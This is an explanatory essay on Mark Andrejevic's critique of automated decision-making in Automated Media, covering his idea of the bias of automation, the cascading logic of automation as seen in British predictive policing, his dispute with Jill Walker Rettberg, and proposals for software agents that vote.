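# Mark Andrejevic's critique of automated neutrality and the post-political fantasy

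## What does Andrejevic mean by the "bias of automation"?

Mark Andrejevic is a professor of media studies at Monash University in Melbourne who writes about surveillance, data mining and popular culture. He argues that an institution makes a political choice when it hands its decisions to a data-driven system, even if it presents that choice as technical. He also argues that nobody can deliver the neutral decisions that promoters of these systems promise. His earlier books include *Reality TV*, *iSpy* (2007) and *Infoglut* (2013), and he wrote *Facial Recognition* (2022) with the education researcher Neil Selwyn. Monash University lists him as a chief investigator in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a national research centre that runs from 2020 to 2027.

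Andrejevic makes this critique most fully in his book *Automated Media* (Routledge, 2020). He claims that automation has a bias of its own, that automating one step creates pressure to automate the next, and that data now replaces deliberation and judgment. The claim about bias supports the other two, and reviewers have found it the easiest to misread.

Andrejevic defines automated media as communication and information technologies that use computerized processes to shape the production, distribution and use of information. Svensson (2020) quotes this definition in a review for the journal *MedieKultur*. It includes the algorithm that picks the next song, as well as software that screens job applicants or watches a street for unusual movement.

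### Two meanings of one word

Andrejevic uses "the bias of automation" to mean the tendencies favored by the decision to automate. In *A Response to Jill Walker Rettberg*, a reply to a critic on his blog, Andrejevic (2020) explains that choosing a media technology in a given society "can privilege particular logics and tendencies". Most discussion of bias in automated systems instead concerns discrimination, such as a hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men or a face-recognition system that fails more often on dark skin. Andrejevic thinks this work is important and well developed, and mostly leaves it to others.

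Andrejevic took this use of "bias" from Harold Innis, a Canadian political economist and historian of communication. In *The Bias of Communication*, Innis (1949) started from the physical properties of writing materials. Stone and clay are durable but heavy, so they preserve knowledge well over time but carry it badly across distance. Papyrus is easy to transport but doesn't last as long. A society that relies on one kind of material comes to emphasize either continuity and religion or administration and law, and Innis called this lopsided emphasis a bias.

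Innis's leading example was ancient Egypt. He associated stone and hieroglyphics with an absolute monarchy that built pyramids to assert its control over time. Papyrus and the brush then spread, a profession of scribes emerged, writing and thought became more secular, and administration reached further. The Sumerians wrote on moist clay. Innis linked the difficulty of moving it to a decentralized society, and the difficulty of drawing on it to the replacement of pictures with the conventional signs of cuneiform.

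The bias in this history lies in what the material makes easy, so it can operate without any scribe favouring one group over another. But Innis did not think that materials act alone. He wanted to appraise a medium's influence "in its cultural setting", and in his account of Greece the culture also shaped the medium. A strong oral tradition there "bent the consonantal alphabet to its demands", turning five letters into vowels so that writing could follow the sound of speech.

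Andrejevic keeps the reference to setting and explains his own version by comparing automation with markets. People who leave a social problem to the market tend to end up counting the kinds of value they can express in numbers. A housing market that treats all buyers alike may still have no way to account for what a neighbourhood means to people who grew up there. A market may also discriminate, if sellers turn some buyers away because of their race, but ending that discrimination would not change the preference for value that can be priced. Andrejevic returned to the comparison in a November 2020 seminar. The abstract, in Deakin Science and Society Network's *The Bias of Automation*, adds that adopting automated systems to make sense of things and to make decisions likewise "entails an embedded set of logics".

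A system could therefore treat groups fairly and still be biased in Andrejevic's sense. Suppose a university lets software choose its students, and auditors find the software equally accurate across sexes, ethnic groups and income brackets. The software still ranks applicants only on what forms and databases record. It probably predicts who will finish the degree, because the university has years of completion records to train it on but no records of who made a seminar better. Staff who used to argue over what kind of student the university exists to teach no longer have an occasion to do so. The university has changed what it means by a good applicant, even though no group has fared worse than another.

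The step from Innis to automation weakens the idea in one respect. Weight and durability are physical properties that stay the same whoever owns the papyrus. Automated systems share no single property of that sort, and many of Andrejevic's examples belong to advertising companies, platforms or police forces, so what looks like a tendency of automation may come from the owner's business. Andrejevic concedes this in his qualification about social context, but the qualification leaves open how the same technology would behave under other owners.

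Some of his readers think he forgets the qualification. Tolonen, Haara and colleagues, in *Subjektin katoamisen uhkakuvat* (roughly, "the threatened disappearance of the subject"), a joint review by a reading group at Tampere University, hear an undertone of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist whom critics often accuse of technological determinism. They write that technology in the book easily comes across as an autonomous actor that shapes society as it likes. Svensson offers a counter-example from his own research in a newsroom, where negotiation and deliberation were central to automating tasks that journalists used to do. He grants that journalism may be an unusual institution. One newsroom cannot refute a claim about a tendency in any case, but such a claim is hard to test unless it specifies the conditions under which the tendency should prevail, and Andrejevic says little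 about them.

### The tendencies he names

The book's abstract divides the bias of automation into pre-emption, operationalism and framelessness. Pre-emption means acting on a predicted event before it happens, without addressing its causes, as when software directs a patrol to the street where it predicts the next burglary.

Operationalism means valuing data for the action it triggers, whether or not it describes or explains anything correctly. Andrejevic's clearest illustration is emotion detection. A camera records a shopper's face, and software classifies it as, say, "sad". The seller has found that people classified this way are more likely to click on a certain advertisement and buy the product, so the system shows it to them. The shopper may not be sad and may just have slept badly, but the error doesn't matter to the seller as long as people with similar faces keep buying.

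Let L be the event that the software applies the label, and B the event that the person buys. The advertisement is worth showing if P(B | L), the probability of a purchase given the label, exceeds P(B), the probability across all shoppers, by enough to cover the advertisement's cost. This condition does not depend on the probability that the label is true of anyone's feelings. An engineer could rename the category "group 14", or drop it and predict purchases directly from the measurements of the face, without necessarily reducing sales. This is what Andrejevic means by calling the emotional state a "vanishing mediator", a link that joins two things and then drops out.

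He is right about the advertisement, but the example favours his argument. The seller still needs accurate data, but about purchases rather than emotions, and a shop records purchases almost without error. Many institutions have no outcome they can measure so reliably. An employer who trains a system on past promotions is predicting what managers decided, and can only hope that the managers recognized good work. Correlations also break when circumstances change, and a seller who never knew why tired faces went with sales will have no warning. So an explanation can be useful even to someone who cares only about results. A wrong label may also matter to the person whose face the camera reads, even if it doesn't matter to the seller, when the label goes to an employer or a border guard instead of an advertiser.

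Other scholars have applied this vocabulary to more serious cases. Fitzgerald (2025), writing about drone warfare in *Death by Data*, describes turning life into data as "biased towards action" and cites Andrejevic on pre-emption in the context of state violence. As in Andrejevic's work, "bias" here means a pull toward intervening, whoever the target is.

Accounts of the book differ on the third tendency. The book's abstract lists framelessness, while Svensson, citing an early page, lists environmentality instead. Both terms are Andrejevic's. The abstract of his 2020 seminar lists all four tendencies and calls them a "partial taxonomy", so he evidently did not mean the list to be complete.

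Environmentality, a word he takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, means governing people by acting on their surroundings. A sign that warns of a speed camera tries to influence the driver's decision by making them think of the fine and slow down. A road system of self-driving cars could keep every vehicle within the limit without anyone deciding to obey. Matthews (2022), in *Review of Mark Andrejevic (2020). Automated Media*, mentions a milder, existing case, the navigation apps that influence where traffic flows through a city. Drivers may still ignore the suggested route, but few know what the app's owner wanted to achieve by suggesting it.

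Framelessness is the impossible ideal of a record so complete that nobody has had to choose what to include. Andrejevic had already devoted a chapter to the idea, *"Framelessness", or the Cultural Logic of Big Data* (2018). It is the ambition about knowledge that accompanies environmentality, which is a way of using power. Surroundings must sense people before they can respond to them, and sensors spread through homes, offices and streets have no obvious point at which to stop collecting data.

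### Why no record is frameless

Andrejevic argues that this ambition fails on logical grounds and that larger computers would not fix the problem. Svensson finds this part of the book very illuminating and compares its reasoning with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In Svensson's summary, a system that predicted behaviour with full accuracy would have to store and search an infinite amount of data, since any omitted fact might turn out to matter. A system that cannot do this has to leave out some data that may be relevant, and choosing what to leave out requires a view, explicit or not, of what is relevant.

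A city that wants to predict accidents at a junction might record traffic volume, speed and weather, but not how the drivers slept or whether a couple in one of the cars was quarrelling. If its engineers add a measure of fatigue, they have decided that fatigue matters, how to measure it and how often, and they have still left out the quarrel. Any further measure would also leave something out. Somebody also has to decide whether a near miss counts as an accident, which more sensor readings cannot settle. The city's predictions, and any decisions it bases on them, are therefore made from a particular standpoint.

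The argument requires only that a record be smaller than what it records, as every real record is, so the world need not be literally infinite. Its conclusion is fairly narrow. It rules out the defence of automation that people have a standpoint and the system does not. More data can still improve an answer once people have fixed the question, as it does in weather forecasting. A choice of what to include need not be arbitrary or unjust either, since some choices are much easier to defend than others. Human judges and officials also select, so the argument is not by itself a reason to prefer them to machines.

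Andrejevic also argues that a complete record would be useless even if it were possible. He refers to Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map as large as the country it depicts. In a passage Matthews quotes, he compares such a map to a story that tries to tell everything at once and is therefore "no story at all". A map helps a traveller because it leaves most of the land out. Andrejevic also draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, for whom a frame is a signal about how to take a message. Matthews gives the example of a satirical article, which readers understand differently in a magazine known for satire than in an academic book. Removing the frame to reach the pure content would lose part of the content.

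The ideal can also do damage outside computing. Andrejevic connects it with conspiracy theories, whose followers, he suggests, end up choosing between an impossible standard of completeness and gut instinct. If only a total account counts as true, anyone can dismiss any actual account as partial, and people have only feeling to guide them. This is plausible, but he offers it as an interpretation of public argument and does not test it on people who hold such theories.

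### The dispute with Jill Walker Rettberg

Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen, reviewed *Automated Media* for the journal *Convergence* early in 2020. Andrejevic asked to respond in the journal, and Rettberg supported the request. The editors declined on policy grounds, so he published his reply on his blog on 25 February.

Her main complaint, as Matthews reports it, was that the book overlooks a large and established literature on biased data and discriminatory outcomes. She cited Safiya Noble's 2018 work on the subject and Lisa Gitelman's 2013 work on how people construct what they then call objective data. She also charged Andrejevic, in a sentence he quotes, with failing to see that total knowledge without a gap between data and reality "is just that, a fantasy". She attributed this failure to his neglect of feminist theory and of intersectional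 theory, which studies how disadvantages linked to race, sex and other traits combine.

Andrejevic replied that she had treated every mention of bias as a mention of discrimination, and had then attributed to him the belief he attacks. The text supports him on total knowledge. He quotes his own statements that the tendencies he describes head in "logically impossible directions" and that the world contains "irreducible uncertainties and gaps in reality". Other reviewers understood this. Svensson and Matthews both present framelessness as something Andrejevic criticizes. Tolonen and colleagues write that he is well aware that total information is not realistic for the time being, which if anything understates his position.

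The book may still have contributed to her misreading. Andrejevic spends many pages on what promoters of automation hope for, and fewer on machines that break down or people who work around them. Although he calls the promoters' goal impossible, this emphasis can leave the impression that they are achieving it. Even Svensson, who understood the argument, came away feeling that the technologies "always work perfectly".

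The complaint about neglected research holds up better. Tolonen and colleagues similarly object that Andrejevic largely ignores the abundant recent research on inequality produced by artificial intelligence, which they say would have given his critique direction or depth. Andrejevic agrees that the connection between the two kinds of bias needs more work. His distinction between them excuses him from surveying studies of discrimination, but those studies are still relevant to his topic. They contain detailed evidence of what happens after an institution installs an automated system, and Svensson finds his argument short of evidence. Gitelman's view that people construct data would even have supported Andrejevic, since it is close to his view that every record has a frame.

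Andrejevic's answer about feminist theory is only half satisfactory. He points out that his final chapter relies on *What Is Sex?* (2017) by Alenka Zupančič, a philosopher who works between feminism and psychoanalysis, and that he took from her an argument for why data and the world can never coincide. So he did not ignore feminist thought. But Zupančič gives him a general reason why representation fails, and the book has much less work like Noble's research on search engines, which shows whom a particular failure hurts.

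Andrejevic notes that Rettberg did not argue that the two kinds of bias are inseparable. They are distinct as concepts, since the imagined admissions software treats groups equally but still narrows what the university looks for, while a prejudiced panel of professors can discriminate without any automation. In working systems they are much harder to separate, for reasons that follow from Andrejevic's own analysis. An employer who judges a hiring system only by how well it predicts past promotions will be satisfied with one that has learned the prejudices of past managers, because those prejudices help it predict. Operationalism leaves out the question of whether the score reflects anything true about the candidate, which would have exposed the prejudice.

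The remedies overlap too. When a face-recognition system fails on dark skin, the obvious fix is to collect more images of dark-skinned people. This may well reduce the discrimination, but it also fits what Andrejevic regards as a structural tendency of automation, which is to treat more data as the cure for any inaccurate system. Making the system equally accurate for everyone does not help people who object to being watched.

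Andrejevic asks what becomes of bias in the ordinary sense once people concede that they can never remove it entirely, but he leaves the answer for others to work out. If every record has a frame, then "unbiased" cannot mean free of any standpoint, and a system can only be fair by some chosen standard. An auditor can check whether the admissions software makes equally many mistakes about rich and poor applicants. But the university's staff and applicants would still have to argue about whether equal error is the right standard when the poor applicants went to worse schools.

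## Does automating one step lead to automating the next?

Andrejevic's second claim is that automating one step leads an institution to automate the next, which he calls the cascading logic of automation. An institution's sensors and databases collect more than its staff can read, so it buys software to make sense of the material. The software then produces predictions faster than staff can act on them, which gives the institution a reason to automate the response too. Andrejevic blames this process for social de-skilling, in which people lose shared skills of judgment and deliberation because they hand the activities that exercise those skills to machines.

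### How the cascade works

Suppose a city installs 2,000 street cameras. They record 48,000 hours of footage a day, and watching all of it would take 6,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The city must leave most of the footage unwatched or use software to search it. Now suppose the software flags 3,000 unusual movements a day, and an operator needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 250 hours, or about 31 shifts. The city could let the software lock gates and send out guards by itself, but it could also hire 31 operators or set the software to flag only the 300 strangest movements.

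So an institution that collects data on this scale can hardly avoid automated processing, but it has several ways to avoid automated response. Andrejevic's historical precedent is also mostly about processing. Drawing on James Beniger's work on the "control revolution," he argues that steam-driven factories and transport moved goods too fast for older methods of coordination, which created a need for the telegraph and later for computers.

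*Final Business Case SOZE* (2026), a decision by the elected commissioner who oversees the Avon and Somerset police in south-west England, provides a current example. Digital evidence in serious cases is growing quickly, and processing most of it by hand is slow, so the force has moved an AI platform from trial to everyday use. The force is moving from collection to automated processing for the reason Andrejevic gives, but sorting evidence faster doesn't commit it to automating arrests or charges.

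To show that automating one stage leads to automating the next, a researcher would have to follow an institution for years and record what its managers did each time a stage became overloaded. If the cascade holds, they would usually automate the next stage, even when they could have hired people, collected less or ignored some of the output.

Andrejevic also uses the idea more broadly in *Automation*, a 2024 essay written with van Toorn, O'Neill and others for the research institute Data & Society. They write that "automation begets automation", meaning that each automated task tends to generate new tasks that an institution must also automate. Evidence for this would have to show that an earlier system created the need for a later one, not just that the number of systems grew. Avon and Somerset Police built more than 30 applications on a data platform called Qlik Sense within a few years,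 but the force's head of performance attributed the programme to the need to stay effective despite budget cuts, according to UKAuthority's *Force uses software platform as basis for two-week turnaround*. Judging by the headline, staff could also build a new application in about two weeks, so even a minor need could justify another one.

A small episode at the same force fits the claim better. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, a 2026 investigation for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine *WIRED*, Wilding and Burgess obtained years of performance scores for a model that predicted burglars. The force said it had never deployed the model. An automated audit had kept scoring it because nobody had deleted a file.

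Andrejevic also thinks the pattern spreads from one area of life to another. In *From pre-emption to slowness*, Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré (2020) discuss predictive policing alongside Amazon's patent for shipping goods before customers order them and a proposal for software that would choose how people vote. Andrejevic also cites course software in universities and standardized job applications, which he thinks prepare people and institutions for automated judgment. These resemblances don't establish that anything spread, since a shop and a police force may both automate to save money. Showing that it did would require evidence of a link between these areas, such as a shared supplier, method or set of records.

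Andrejevic identifies how automation spread in some cases. In *To Preempt a Thief*, Andrejevic (2017) reports that the Los Angeles police worked with two university professors who had done predictive analytics for the US military, and that the resulting product, PredPol, borrowed equations from the study of earthquake aftershocks. In Bristol, automation spread through data. Wilding and Burgess describe risk models for children there that combined police files with records of school absences, rent arrears and free school meals.

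### Prevention, deterrence and pre-emption

Andrejevic thinks the pressure to automate comes from pre-emption, which he contrasts with two older approaches to crime, prevention and deterrence. Prevention means trying to change the conditions that lead people to offend, for instance through schooling, jobs or the midnight basketball programmes that American cities once ran for young people. Deterrence means leaving those conditions alone and threatening potential offenders with punishment.

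Deterrence works only if people notice the threat, but it needs very little data. A patrol car with a mannequin at the wheel can slow traffic for a while. The classic example is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates always see the central tower but never know whether a guard is watching, so they behave as if one is.

A pre-emptive system has to actually watch people, because it assumes that some of them will ignore any threat. Nobody knows in advance who those people are or which facts will identify them, so there is always a reason to collect more data. A program called HunchLab, for example, used the locations of bars and churches, the dates of home games and the phases of the moon. And because the causes of crime remain, there will be more thefts to predict. Andrejevic describes this as a self-reinforcing spiral, in which the failure to address causes leads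 to ever more comprehensive surveillance.

Pre-emption also requires acting before a deadline, which is Andrejevic's main reason for expecting the response to be automated. But PredPol's developers aimed to predict where crime would happen in the next 10 to 12 hours, which leaves a sergeant plenty of time to question the forecast and send the patrol elsewhere. Andrejevic and his co-authors also mention a start-up whose camera is supposed to recognize a punch after it starts and before it lands. Only a machine could respond to that warning in time. The pressure to automate the response is therefore much weaker in the kind of policing he discusses most than in cases where the warning is shorter than human reaction time.

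Prediction doesn't have to lead to pre-emption either. Chicago police used an algorithm to list about 400 people they thought likely to be involved in violence, and an officer then visited a 22-year-old on the list to warn him that the police were watching. Andrejevic recognizes this as the older, disciplinary approach. The former police officer who led Bristol's data team wanted to find families in trouble early enough for social workers to help, which is closer to prevention. The same risk score can lead to a patrol, a warning or an offer of support, depending on who receives it and what they have the money to do.

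### The arrests in Santa Cruz

Promoters of PredPol often told a story from Santa Cruz, California, an early customer. Police went to a parking structure that the software had listed for that time of day, found two women peering into cars, and arrested them. Andrejevic and colleagues think the story caught on because it seemed to show police arriving just before a crime.

Police arrested the two women on outstanding warrants and for drug possession. The arrests don't show that the women were about to steal something, though they may have been. Officers could have made the same arrests on any street where they happened to check them. Andrejevic's accounts vary. In 2017 he quoted a newspaper report that the women were "trying to break into cars". The 2020 article gives the actual grounds for arrest near the start, but later describes the case as police "literally arresting a crime in progress".

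The story was useful to PredPol partly because clear successes are hard to find. If the software forecasts a burglary and a patrol goes to the street, but no burglary follows, the patrol may have scared off the burglar or the forecast may have been wrong. The police record looks the same in both cases. Andrejevic and his co-authors conclude that crimes "cannot be both accurately predicted and demonstrably prevented at the same time", except when police catch someone in the act.

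This holds for a single crime, but they apply it too broadly. A police force could toss a coin each day to decide whether to patrol the places on its list, then compare reported burglaries on days with and without patrols. It could then estimate how many burglaries the patrols had stopped, though not which ones. To attribute any of that reduction to the software, it would also need to know how well patrols worked in places that human analysts chose.

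PredPol's researchers published such a comparison for Los Angeles. They credited the software with 4.3 fewer crimes a week, a fall of 7.4 per cent, and human analysts with two fewer. Andrejevic points out that they measured both against a projection of how much crime would have occurred without the patrols. The result therefore depends on how accurate that projection is.

Extra patrols can also produce evidence that appears to support a forecast. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 100 drug offences a month, of which ordinary patrols detect ten. If the software marks one neighbourhood as high-risk, the police send more officers there and detect 20. The records then show twice as much crime there as in the other neighbourhood, although both had the same number of offences, and software that learns from those records will mark it again. Van Toorn and colleagues call this logic "self-fulfilling".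 It is most dangerous with offences that police find by looking, such as the drug possession in Santa Cruz. It distorts burglary figures less, because victims report burglaries wherever the patrols are.

Andrejevic and his co-authors expected faith in such systems to replace rigorous testing. But Wilding and Burgess report that Kent Police, the first British force to try predictive policing, cancelled its PredPol contract after finding it "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime.

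### What British officers said

In the 2020 article, Andrejevic and colleagues also test the cascade against what people do at work, using documents and interviews with senior managers and frontline staff from two earlier research projects on British policing. One concerned the National Domestic Extremism and Disorder Intelligence Unit, which set up a team in 2012 to monitor social media before and during protests and other events. The team looked for words that might suggest a threat and for signs of how many people would come, where they would gather and what mood they were in.

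The other project concerned Avon and Somerset Police, who piloted Qlik Sense in 2016. They used it to assess staff performance, map crime and rate the risk that known offenders posed, sometimes adding outside data on weather or the local population.

Interviewees in both places ranked professional judgment above the software. A manager called automated analysis "one tool in the tool-box". An Avon and Somerset officer said it became much more effective once staff accepted that it "wasn't the be-all-and-end-all". Managers assured sceptical colleagues that the team, not the model, decided whom to prioritize. But in the BBC's *Apps cut crime in Avon and Somerset, claims police chief*, the manager of the Avon and Somerset control centre praised the applications for providing "one voice of truth".

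The force favoured the model more than these statements suggest. Managers traced gaps in the data to individual officers and held them responsible. The force trained staff to enter information in a form that suited the software. Frontline staff who acted against the model's advice had to record and explain the decision.

The interviews count against a simple version of the cascade, because the police had not automated the final decision at either site. But the rule about explanations shows how a person can keep the power to decide and gradually stop using it. An officer who follows the score has nothing extra to write and can point to the score if something goes wrong, while one who ignores it has to justify the choice and will look reckless if the person goes on to offend. The article doesn't describe any similar duty to explain a decision to follow the score.

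Police have good reason to record officers' departures from the model, since the explanations could show where it fails and protect the public from officers' whims. The effect depends on what managers do with the explanations and how often officers still disagree with the model. The article gives no figures on this. It relies on interviews with staff, and police who want to reassure the public have a reason to stress their own judgment.

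The authors add that people may come to see the human decision-maker as "training wheels for full automation". As officers rely on the system, they lose the experience they would need to challenge it. This could happen, but it also makes the cascade hard to refute. If an automated response confirms the theory and a human response counts as a temporary stage, no observation at a single moment can contradict it, so later evidence about the same force is valuable.

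Avon and Somerset Police says in *Data science* that it has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013 and that an officer still finalizes each decision. Wilding and Burgess found at least 23 models and an application designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. The force greatly expanded collection and processing in a decade but did not go on to automate the response.

In Bristol, people even reversed part of the process. The police wanted to use the same approach to score children across five council areas, but talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled. The police stopped using Bristol's social data and ran the models on police records alone. Council staff then noticed that recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries. One worker had been checking a list of 30 names in detail but mostly gave up because it took too much time. This was the kind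 of overload involved in the cascade, and the worker responded by ignoring the output. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both of its models for child exploitation.

There are still reasons to doubt that human oversight worked well. The force's website describes an ethics group that reviews every data science project, but a spokesperson told the reporters that the group had never met because no potential ethical issue had arisen with any model. In ICO's *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (2025), the information regulator found that the force had broken freedom of information law by failing to answer parts of a request about its reoffending model. According to the force's latest audit data, the model in its offender application identifies only one in three of the people who go on to offend, and a quarter of the people it flags do not go on to offend. Officers need such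 figures to know when to overrule a score.

### Is the cascade a slippery slope?

Svensson finds the cascade metaphor "somewhat deterministic". It reminds him of school anti-drug campaigns in which a first taste of marijuana led to heroin. He doubts that automating data collection and processing will necessarily lead to automated decisions. He also can't always tell whether the book is a warning or a description of the present.

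Andrejevic's slippery-slope argument depends on how well he explains each step. He gives good reasons why mass collection leads to automated processing. For the step to automated response, he relies on urgency and the appeal of efficiency, which other considerations can outweigh. Svensson's word "necessarily" is stronger than Andrejevic's own wording, which is often about tendencies and pressures. But the 2024 essay describes new tasks that "must also be automated", which invites the objection.

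Staff in Bristol abandoned two models because they were bad, which supports Svensson's complaint that the machines in the book always seem to work. But failure doesn't always stop automation. The Indian government linked its digital identity scheme, Aadhaar, to other state programmes even though the scheme's scanners could not recognize everyone. Maitreya Shah, a co-author of the 2024 essay, could not enrol because the technology failed to read his iris, and he then had trouble obtaining health care and government services. He could not ignore the failed scan the way Bristol's social workers could ignore a bad score and carry on with their jobs.

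Svensson's own newsroom research and two other studies he cites found that people still deliberate over automation. He concludes that automation produces new mixtures of human and machine work as well as de-skilling. The police interviews, from a study Andrejevic co-wrote in the year the review appeared, support him but also show a limit to his argument. Officers still negotiated over the software, but the rules made agreement easier than dissent, so the fact that people still discuss automation does not show how much influence they have.

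The 2024 essay comes closer to Svensson's position. Van Toorn and colleagues warn that "we ought not exaggerate the power of technology to entirely eviscerate politics", because automated systems remain embedded in society. They cite a coalition of disabled people in Manchester that was starting legal action over a welfare-fraud algorithm, and campaigners against police surveillance in Los Angeles. If the cascade is a pressure that opponents can resist, the claim is easier to defend than one about an inevitable sequence. But it also predicts less, because it doesn't explain why resistance succeeds in some places and fails in others.

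### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

British ministers have kept investing in prediction. In 2025 the UK government promoted an AI crime map, and the policing minister said such investments would help prevent crime "from happening in the first place". By January 2026 police chiefs were evaluating around 100 AI projects, and predictive policing was among the tools under consideration, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. In June the government opened PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years (*Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026).

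Avon and Somerset's experiment has directly influenced national policy through Andy Marsh, the force's former chief constable. Marsh now runs the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales. He has said that effective AI should be "injected like heroin" into police work, a phrase that happens to echo Svensson's comparison, but he also wants tools rigorously evaluated before they spread. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the campaign group Liberty calls for binding rules, including a named person accountable for every AI-assisted decision.

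The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has described her ambition for AI and live facial recognition as a "panopticon", according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. In Andrejevic's terms, a panopticon works by deterrence, which he thinks automated surveillance is moving beyond. Governments evidently want both deterrence and detection. A facial-recognition van can deter people who notice it and also identify a wanted person who doesn't.

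American agencies have moved in different directions. Los Angeles police let their contract with Flock Safety, which supplies number-plate cameras, expire in July 2026 while they sought stronger protections for the data, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026). Talks were continuing, so this was a pause, but it shows that a police force can interrupt collection itself. Around San Francisco, many agencies are buying data-analysis software from Peregrine. Critics there told Firstenberg (2026), in *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software*, that it threatens privacy and could increase racial profiling. Chohlas-Wood (2026), by contrast, argues in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* that such technology can make policing fairer as well as more effective.

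The US Border Patrol provides the closest match to Andrejevic's account of pre-emption. Techdirt's *predictive policing* relays a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Human officers still make every stop, so this kind of pre-emption doesn't depend on automating the last step of the cascade.

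## Why does he call decision-making without politics a fantasy, and whose interests does it serve?

Andrejevic's third claim is that institutions now offer data as a replacement for deliberation and judgment, a way of governing he calls post-political. This worries him most, and keeping a person at the last step does not prevent it. An officer can make every stop in person and still treat the choice of whom to stop as a technical matter.

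Political theorists such as Chantal Mouffe use "post-political" for the belief that public questions have correct technical answers, so that experts can bypass conflict over values and interests. Mouffe thinks such conflict is permanent, and also distrusts theories in which reasoned discussion ends in agreement. Andrejevic uses the term differently. In his 2017 article on predictive policing, he cites Simone Chambers, an interpreter of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Chambers traces deliberation partly to "the intuition that talking is better than fighting". Andrejevic calls pre-emption "decidedly postpolitical" because it means acting before anyone has talked. He wants to protect the discussion itself, in which people explain themselves and may come to understand each other.

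### From too much information to no politics

In Andrejevic's account, promoters of automated decisions start from the fact that any public question now comes with more information than a citizen or a parliament can read. They infer that politics goes wrong because people cannot process it all, and that machines should decide instead because they can process it. Matthews quotes Andrejevic's summary of this conclusion: "let the machines sort it out".

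Andrejevic thinks people lack judgment, the ability to weigh reasons together with others, more than they lack processing capacity. *False Positivism*, a Real Life essay on data-driven government, describes a case from the pandemic that supports his view. A Covid-19 model predicted high infection rates in prisons and overburdened hospitals. Officials used it as grounds for releasing some prisoners early, while other people cited it to argue for more surveillance technology inside prisons. Both sides could accept all the model's predictions and still disagree about how many people should be locked up.

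The essay criticizes the design theorist Benjamin Bratton, who defends something close to the view Andrejevic attacks. Bratton wants automated mechanisms of government that can run again and again "without the trouble of new deliberation". His example is the water tap. Someone once decided where the water comes from and who receives it, so people don't have to argue about it each morning. He also suggests that people who cannot get medical care may object less to being treated as data than to going without care. Bratton is right that a society can't reopen every settled question, but a tap works this way only while people accept the original decision. In a drought, or in a district without pipes, they have to argue about it again, and they can do that only if they know that someone made the decision in the first place.

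In *The Future of Critique*, an interview (Sylvia and Andrejevic, 2016), Andrejevic treats the idea as a fantasy because he doubts that data can ever be independent of the people who collect it and write the algorithms. He thinks no record can be frameless for the same reason. But people can still build towards a goal they will never reach. At the start of *Automated Media*, Andrejevic describes how this goal turns ordinary people into an obstacle, because unpredictable individuals "threaten to gum up the works" of an automated society. He understands the appeal of doing without politics. He tells Sylvia that politics has failed often enough to alarm anyone, but it still seems to him "the only way out".

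### Software agents that vote

Andrejevic's main example is César Hidalgo's proposal to give every citizen a software agent that votes. Hidalgo, then at MIT and now at the University of Toulouse, presented it in a 2018 TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*. He begins with low turnout, citing a median of 67 per cent in presidential elections over 30 years and 24 per cent in New York's latest mayoral election. He then argues that elected representatives are democracy's weak spot, since anyone who wants to capture a democracy can capture the representatives or the way people choose them.

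Citizens could avoid that weakness by voting on every law themselves, but the work would overwhelm them. In one two-year US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. Hidalgo calls this a problem of "cognitive bandwidth". In *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to common questions, he adds that participation stays low even when the stakes are high. Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million in one round, yet only a few proposals attracted more than a few dozen votes.

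A user would give the agent data, such as reading habits or answers to a questionnaire, and pick a prediction algorithm from an open market. The agent would then predict how the user would vote on each bill before parliament. The user could correct a wrong prediction, require the agent to ask every time, or let it act without asking. The country would have a senate with as many senators as citizens.

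Hidalgo is more cautious than the title of his talk suggests. He proposes unofficial, non-binding trials, and says that he does not want to replace existing democracy and that the technology was not ready. He grants that making laws requires debate, and hopes that a newspaper or university could start one by publishing the agents' predicted votes. Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo have since tested language models as such agents in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*. SWI swissinfo.ch reports a similar proposal by the researchers Gersbach and Martinelli for "Digital Twin Citizens" in direct democracies such as Switzerland.

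In *Social de-skilling*, an essay for a Monash University magazine, Andrejevic (2019) describes Hidalgo's plan loosely. He writes that the agents would choose candidates, but Hidalgo wants them to vote on bills. Hidalgo complains that many people who answered a Twitter poll about his talk made the same mistake. Andrejevic also leaves out that the trials would be non-binding. His main objection doesn't depend on these details, because it applies to any agent that votes in a person's place.

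### What a correct prediction would miss

Andrejevic concedes that a well-made agent might predict people's votes very accurately, and he sets aside the question of who would own it. He objects that people inform themselves for more than voting every few years, which he calls "the tip of the civic iceberg". They discuss public issues, and in doing so form their views and learn to recognize other people's claims and the interests they share.

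Suppose a voter opposes a new housing estate, then changes her mind at a public meeting after hearing from a neighbour whose grown children can't afford to live nearby. An agent trained on her past would have voted against the estate. If she had relied on it, she would have skipped the meeting, kept her old view and found the prediction correct. The agent would have seemed accurate partly because relying on it made her miss the chance to change her mind.

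A better agent might avoid this error. According to SWI swissinfo.ch, Gersbach and Martinelli's agent would consult the same sources as the person it represents. It might therefore predict that the argument for the estate would persuade her, in which case it would cast the right vote. But she would still not have met the neighbour or learned anything more about the neighbour's life.

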